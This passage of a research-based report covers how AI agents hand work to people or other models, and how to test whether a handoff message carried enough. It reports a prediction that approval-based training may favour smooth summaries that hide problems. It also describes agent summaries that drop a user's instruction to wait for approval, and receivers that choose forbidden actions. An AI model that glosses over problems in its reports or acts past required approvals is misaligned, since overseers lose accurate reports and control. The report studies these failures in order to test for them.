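Even a complete report is of little use if the reader no longer has the skill or attention to act on it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this more likely. An agent's supervisor has to pursue her own goal while judging actions that arrive faster than she can review them. Because she seldom has to intervene, her attention drifts and she starts to take shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The supervisor also gets less practice at the work itself. If the agent then fails at something difficult, she has to take over with weaker skills and a poorer understanding of the situation.

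The idea goes back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation. The Air France 447 copilots, for example, lacked practice in hand-flying at high altitude.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the reports themselves could get worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident, simplified summaries over ones that draw attention to a problem. The prediction is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

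Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorize. That is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Their evidence of declining ability includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well someone takes over from an agent.

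Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust an agent more than they should because it has provided one. Their own remedies therefore include changes to how people work:

- The supervisor writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
- She regularly does the underlying work without AI.
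- Her employer plants known errors in the agent's output to see whether she catches them.
- Reviewers compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log.

The last of these resembles the comparison in Bishop and colleagues' system, but uses the agent's account instead of the player's note. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest dividing long periods of supervision into shifts so that people can rest. Each change of shift would be a new handoff, in which the outgoing supervisor would have to explain both the agent's work and her own concerns about it.

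None of these studies had a person take over a job that an agent had left half done. In the game, the senders were people and nobody took over. The clinicians mostly rated or edited notes, and Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment. Their work therefore can't show whether a better report or a better-prepared reader would make more difference.

### When a customer reaches a person

Customer-service products such as Copilot Studio pass conversations from AI agents to people, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* found no sign that they test the recipient's understanding. The paper relied on the products' documentation, so a company that uses these products may have its own checks.

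The paper proposes a "tested handover", in which the receiving team must explain what it is taking on, apply the relevant information, find the right experts and identify unresolved questions. Any gaps lead to further clarification before the team relies on the handover. The paper also recommends matching the amount of checking to the responsibility. The proposal comes from a design analysis with hypothetical cases, so its benefits have not been measured.

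The guide *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises developers to keep recording after a person takes over, until the customer's problem is solved or the session ends. The record should include the reason for the handoff, the context passed on, the waiting time, what the person did, and whether that person had enough context. In the refund case, this record would connect the second payment to the note that omitted the first. The guide also recommends tracking how often handoffs occur, because avoiding an unnecessary handoff can help more than improving its message.

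## Tests of whether a handoff carried enough

A shop that records every escalated case until someone closes it will eventually notice a double refund, but only after paying twice. Testing the handoff message can reveal missing information earlier. The tests range from reading the message to watching someone work from it, and no single test catches every omission.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
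|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the message against a list | Missing items | Anything that isn't on the list, and whether the receiver uses the rest | Agreeing on the list |
| Question the receiver before work resumes | Facts that didn't get across | Knowledge that the receiver has but doesn't act on | Writing questions for each case |
| Compare results with the message and with the best context | The total loss from a poor message | Which item caused the loss | Running every task twice |
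| Measure rediscovery cost | Extra work that success rates hide | A receiver who should have checked but didn't | Logging every step |
| Remove or falsify one item | Whether the receiver notices | Errors that the tester didn't think of | Building a safe copy of the system |
| Check each constraint in the message and in the action | Damaged messages that happened to do no harm | Very rare violations | Labeling every constraint |
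| Repeat under time pressure and with a newcomer | Messages that work only for an unhurried insider | The shock of a real emergency | Finding new receivers |

### Auditing the message

To audit a handoff, the tester lists what that kind of handoff must contain and marks which items the message includes. In the refund case, the list would contain the completed payment, the ban on a second one and the supervisor who can lift the ban. The tester can do this quickly, before anyone resumes the work.

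The result depends on which items are on the list. UK AISI's default prompt for summaries has five headings: task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A summary could have something under all five and still omit Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval.

Experts also disagree about what belongs on a list. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* compared doctors' handoffs with what a group of experts considered necessary. On average, the doctors passed on 51.9 percent of the essential items, and 37.2 percent of what they passed on was relevant. According to the paper, these low scores partly reflect differences of opinion. It cites a study in which individual experts' answers differed from the group's consensus by 59 percent.

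A language model can do part of the audit. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), two models judged 300 entries from agents' summaries, such as decisions and open tasks. Both were better at telling whether an entry had a source in the record than whether it was correct. When one judge said an entry had a source, it was right 96.9 percent of the time, but it recognized only 64.2 percent of the entries that had one. In the refund note, "the customer has not received his refund" would pass a source check because the customer wrote that, but the check would not reveal that the agent had already paid.

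### Questioning the receiver

Asking the receiver is a better test of whether a message got across than asking the sender. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed junior doctors at a children's service in Chicago about 72 patients. Each outgoing doctor predicted what the incoming doctor would name as the most important information. In 60 percent of cases, the most important item had not got across, although the outgoing doctor believed it had. To-do items got across 65 percent of the time, but facts about the patient only 38 percent. The doctors still rated the handoffs highly.

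Receivers' ratings of their own understanding are a weak test of a handoff. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 earlier reviews and found that self-ratings agree poorly with tests of what people know. One explanation in that literature is that self-ratings measure confidence and workload instead.

Endsley's freeze-and-ask method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests knowledge directly. The tester stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions about all three levels of situation awareness. Afterwards the tester compares the answers with what was true at that moment. For the refund, the tester would let the colleague read the note, hide it and ask:

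- What has the agent already done?
- What does that mean for the customer's request?
- What will probably happen if you do nothing before Thursday?

The wording of a test question can give away the answer. Asking "Did the agent already send the money?" might prompt the recipient to open the ledger when the note alone would not have.

SAGAT has a good record in simulators. Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. The meta-analysis appears to be by Endsley, since her company, SA Technologies, lists a meta-analysis comparing SAGAT with its main rival among its publications. Endsley invented SAGAT, so she has an interest in how well it performs. The figures also assume that the expected differences were real.

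Critics object that SAGAT tests memory rather than awareness. *Measuring Driver Perception* makes this objection and adds that freeze probes work only in simulators. An air traffic controller also doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if she knows where to find it on the screen. The rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), therefore leaves the displays visible and measures how long people take to answer. SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64 percent of studies, and 6 of 15 studies found that it harmed performance or increased workload. None of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT, although some reviews still call it intrusive.

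The result of a test can depend on what its questions are about. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested both methods on 12 air traffic control instructors, who received a relief briefing before each half-hour simulation. In the freeze condition, instructors who correctly answered more questions about the future left fewer control actions undone at the end, while those who correctly answered more questions about the present left more undone. The four who did well only on the present left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. These groups are tiny, but the difference is a reason to ask what will happen next as well as what has happened so far.

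### Comparing results in pairs

The test that most closely follows the definition of context sufficiency gives the same receiver each task twice, once with the message and once with the best available context. It works well with language models because they can start each attempt without memory of the other.

In an invented example, a model takes over 200 tasks each way.

| | Succeeds with the message | Fails with the message |
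|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the best context** | 148 | 20 |
| **Fails with the best context** | 8 | 24 |

It succeeds in 168 tasks with the best context and 156 with the message, or 84 and 78 percent. The difference of minus 6 points comes entirely from the 28 tasks with different outcomes, of which 20 got worse with the message and 8 got better. If *b* is the number that got worse, *c* the number that got better and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

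√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 144/200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval from about minus 11.1 to minus 0.9 points.

If the shop tolerates a loss of 5 points, the message fails because the interval doesn't lie entirely above minus 5. The true loss could be as small as 1 point, but the shop wants evidence that it is no more than 5, and this result doesn't provide it.

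Passing such a test can take many tasks. If the message lowered the success rate by only 2 points and the same share of pairs differed, the shop would need about 600 tasks to show that the loss was below 5 points. Without pairing it would need even more, because two separate sets of 200 tasks with the same success rates would give a margin of error of ±7.7 points, compared with ±5.1 for the pairs.

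Some pairs would differ even if the two contexts were identical, because a model doesn't always do the same thing twice. Running some tasks twice with the best context shows how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

The shop also has to decide in advance what counts as success. In the takeover benchmark, Li, Maeda and colleagues found that Kimi K2 met every requirement on 67 more tasks with the structured account than with the recent transcript, but its average share of requirements met was 3.3 points lower. A tester who chose the measure after seeing these results could have concluded that either format was better.

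### Why the full history may be the wrong reference

The complete record can be too low a standard for judging a handoff, as it was for GPT-5.4 in the takeover benchmark. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' accuracy fell by 14 to 85 percent as the context grew longer, even though it still contained all the relevant information.

A better reference for the refund would be a short account that someone has checked against the ledger, with the full log available for lookups. The account must contain only what could be known at the time of the handoff. If the bank confirmed the payment two days later, including that confirmation would set a standard that no sender could meet.

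The best reference may differ between receivers, so the tester can try several on a few practice tasks and keep the one with the best results. The comparison should then use new tasks. If the tester chose the reference using the same 200 tasks, some of its advantage would be luck, and the message would look worse than it is.

### Checking a summary against what happens next

An agent that summarizes its own record can test the summary against the steps it takes while the summary is being written. In Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, one process writes the summary while the agent continues from the original record. The agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps in web searches and 3.7 in programming before the summary is ready. A separate call to a language model then checks whether the summary contains the facts that those steps used and supports the same plan. If it doesn't,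 the system repairs the summary before the agent relies on it.

In one example, an agent was searching among three candidates. It had partly verified Tom, the correct candidate, but the summary listed only the other two. The agent continued from that summary and never returned to Tom. With the original record, its next step would have been to keep checking him, and a judge could have noticed that he was missing from the summary.

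Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points in programming and by 1.3 to 4.6 in web searches. It also took 11 to 40 percent less time, because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. In a separate programming test, writing the summary in parallel without a judge saved time but hardly improved success, so the improvement in success came from the judge's check. The agents were fairly small models, and the programming tests compacted the record after only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Stronger models with longer records may gain less.

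The judge sees only the next few steps. In programming, 88 percent of the errors that compaction caused first appeared within three steps, but the judge could miss the rest. It might also have missed the loss of Yue's instruction to wait. If her agent had spent its next three steps listing emails, none of them would have depended on her approval, and the judge would have had little reason to notice that the instruction was missing.

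The check also treats the agent's own continuation as the standard. If the agent was already heading in the wrong direction, a summary that keeps it going that way will pass.

### Measuring rediscovery

To measure how much the receiver has to rediscover, the tester changes only the handoff message and counts the receiver's steps, as KC and Budathoki did. A company that cares about delay should also record how many minutes pass before the receiver does something new, because step counts don't measure time. This kind of test is easy to run at scale with models. KC and Budathoki used 6,120 runs to check whether their results depended on which model had begun the work.

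When a person receives the handoff, an observer can record which sources they consult. McSweeney and colleagues (2013), in *Answering questions on call*, followed junior doctors in a children's hospital for 77 hours after their evening handoffs. Nurses, parents and others asked them 260 questions about patients they had taken over. The doctors said they had used the written or spoken handoff for 32.6 percent of their answers. For more than half, they drew on general medical knowledge. Some questions concern things no outgoing doctor could have known, so needing another source doesn't always mean the handoff had a gap.

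Watching whether people use a handoff is also more reliable than asking them afterwards. The doctors reported using the written handoff for 7 percent of their answers, but the observer saw them look at it for 21 percent.

A short rediscovery time can be a bad sign. A colleague who pays a customer a second refund by mistake, without checking, has spent no time rediscovering anything. The tester therefore has to consider errors as well as rediscovery time.

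### Removing or falsifying one item

The tester deletes or changes one item in a good message and watches whether the receiver asks, checks or goes ahead. Deleting "paid on Monday" from the refund message shows whether the colleague depends on it. Changing it to "payment failed" shows whether she trusts a false statement over the ledger. Both versions need a copy of the payment system in which no real money moves.

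Sun and colleagues ran a similar test, repairing their damaged messages with only three of the four parts of a constraint. When they left out the stop label, the executor recognized the block in only 40.6 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 7.0 percent. When they left out any one of the other parts, recognition stayed above 90 percent and no executor chose a forbidden action. Some of the damaged messages already mentioned the part left out of the repair, so the test may understate how much each part matters. The tester has to delete every mention of an item to remove it properly.

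Durso and colleagues planted errors in the simulated traffic. In separate simulations, a pilot read back an instruction incorrectly or failed to follow it, or a coworker entered the wrong route for an aircraft. The instructors noticed only about half of these errors. Their answers to the freeze questions didn't predict how many errors they noticed when working alone, which suggests that questioning a receiver can't replace testing with planted errors.

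A test case can't show whether a handoff message carried enough if the receiver can solve it without the message. When Li, Maeda and colleagues built the takeover benchmark, they gave a model only the final request or only the user's messages to see whether each task required the earlier history. They also checked that the task was possible with enough information. Of 1,130 candidate tasks, 739 passed. A shop could remove the handoff note and discard the cases that staff still handle correctly, unless it wants to know how often they check the ledger without the note.

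### Checking constraints twice

For each constraint, the tester checks separately whether the message preserved its force and whether the receiver respected it. A test that checks only the receiver's actions can miss a weakened constraint. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, light summaries weakened 25 percent of the constraints but led to no forbidden actions. More ordinary handoff messages weakened all of them, and receivers then chose a forbidden action in 54.2 percent of runs.

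A message that weakened the constraint still needs repair even if the receiver obeyed the constraint, because the receiver may have been careful or lucky, or a permission setting may have blocked the action. Rewriting the message is unlikely to help much if it stated the constraint clearly and the receiver broke it anyway.

Even if the receiver takes no forbidden action in 200 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent, because at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 200. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives this upper limit approximately. In a shop with 10,000 escalated refunds a year, 1.5 percent would mean 150 duplicate payments, or 75,000 dollars at 500 dollars each. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs with no violations.

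### Adding time pressure and a newcomer

A message that works for a colleague with a free afternoon may fail for one who has ten minutes before a deadline, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a realistic time limit, or a step limit if the receiver is a model.

The receiver in this test should not have seen the earlier work. Someone who helped prepare the case, or overheard the customer's call, may fill gaps in the message from memory without realizing it. Otherwise, the receiver should know about as much as the person who will actually take over. The instructors in Durso and colleagues' study knew the simulated airspace but not the traffic, much like a controller returning from a break. A person on her first day in the shop would need more explanation, and if she would never handle refunds alone, her failure is weak evidence that the message was inadequate.

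A time limit can't reproduce the startle of a real emergency like the one on flight 447.

### A bad message or a poor receiver?

When a handoff fails, the quickest way to find out why is to have the same receiver try again with the best context. The pattern across repeated attempts is more informative than any single attempt.

| With the message | With the best context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
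| Fails | Succeeds | The message lacks something this receiver needs |
| Fails | Fails | The receiver is too weak or the task is too hard |
| Succeeds after much more work | Succeeds quickly | The message leaves the receiver to rediscover facts |
| Succeeds | Fails | The supposed best context is too long or misleading |

The tester can also give the same message to different receivers. If several capable receivers fail, the problem is probably in the message. If only one fails, the tester can ask what that receiver understood. If a colleague doesn't know about the payment even though it was in the note, she may have found the note hard to read. If she knows about it and pays again anyway, she needs training or the payment system needs a block.

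Whether a handoff passes a test depends on the receiver as well as the message. KC and Budathoki point out that a strong model may solve a task without any context by reconstructing what happened, while a weak one may fail even with a good handoff. So a message that works for the shop's most experienced colleague still needs to be tested with an average one.

### Why people need different tests

A model can attempt the same frozen case a thousand times, but a person should see each case only once because they will remember it. A colleague who first handles the refund with the best context already knows about the payment when she gets the agent's note. Some colleagues should therefore get the message and others the best context.

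People also learn the task as they go, so Durso and colleagues varied the order of the questioning methods and rotated them across three traffic scenarios to keep practice or an easy scenario from favoring one method. In the refinery experiment, every pair used the structured log second, so practice could have favored it.

Small samples are harder to avoid, because a few colleagues who handle many cases can't replace a larger group. If twenty colleagues handle ten cases each, the 200 results contain less information than 200 independent ones, since one careless person affects ten of them. The formula for paired tasks would give too narrow an interval.

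Rare mistakes are especially hard to test for in people. If a colleague overlooks a warning once in 500 cases, a test of realistic length probably won't catch it. Planting more warnings produces more data, but people who find one in every third message will start to look for them. Most messages in the test should therefore be ordinary, and the tester shouldn't assume that people miss warnings at the same rate in everyday work.

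### A minimal test plan

Suppose the online shop wants to test its support agent before letting it escalate refund cases to people. It could start with twelve colleagues and twenty past cases that none of them has seen.

1. **Set the standard.** Write down what counts as a correct outcome, which actions the colleagues must not take and how large a loss is acceptable. Include several cases in which the agent has already paid or is waiting for a supervisor's approval.
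2. **Audit the messages.** Have the agent write a message for each case, and compare it with the ledger and the list of required items. For every constraint, check that the message says what must not happen, what has to happen first, who can approve it and what the colleague may do meanwhile. Fix obvious gaps before using anyone's time.
3. **Compare outcomes.** Give each colleague ten cases in a copy of the shop's software that moves no money, five with the agent's message and five with a checked account of the case. Arrange them so that three people handle each case each way. Record the outcome, any forbidden action, the minutes taken and the records opened.
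4. **Ask three questions.** In half of the cases of each kind, hide the message before work starts and ask what the agent has done, what the colleague must not do and what will probably happen next. The other half shows whether the questions themselves change how people work.
5. **Make it harder.** Give everyone two extra cases, one with the completed payment deleted from the message and one with five minutes to answer. Analyze these separately.
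6. **Keep watching.** After launch, follow every escalated case until someone closes it, and repeat the tests when the shop changes the agent's model or instructions.

At ten minutes a case, the colleagues would need about 24 hours. A test of this size is enough to find a message that regularly misleads people, but not to show that the loss is below 5 points. With 60 cases each way and a success rate of around 80 percent, the margin of error would be about 14 points in either direction, even if the cases were independent. If nobody made a second payment in the 60 cases with the agent's message, the true rate could still be about 5 percent. The shop should therefore have its software block second payments without a supervisor's approval from the first day, whatever the test results.
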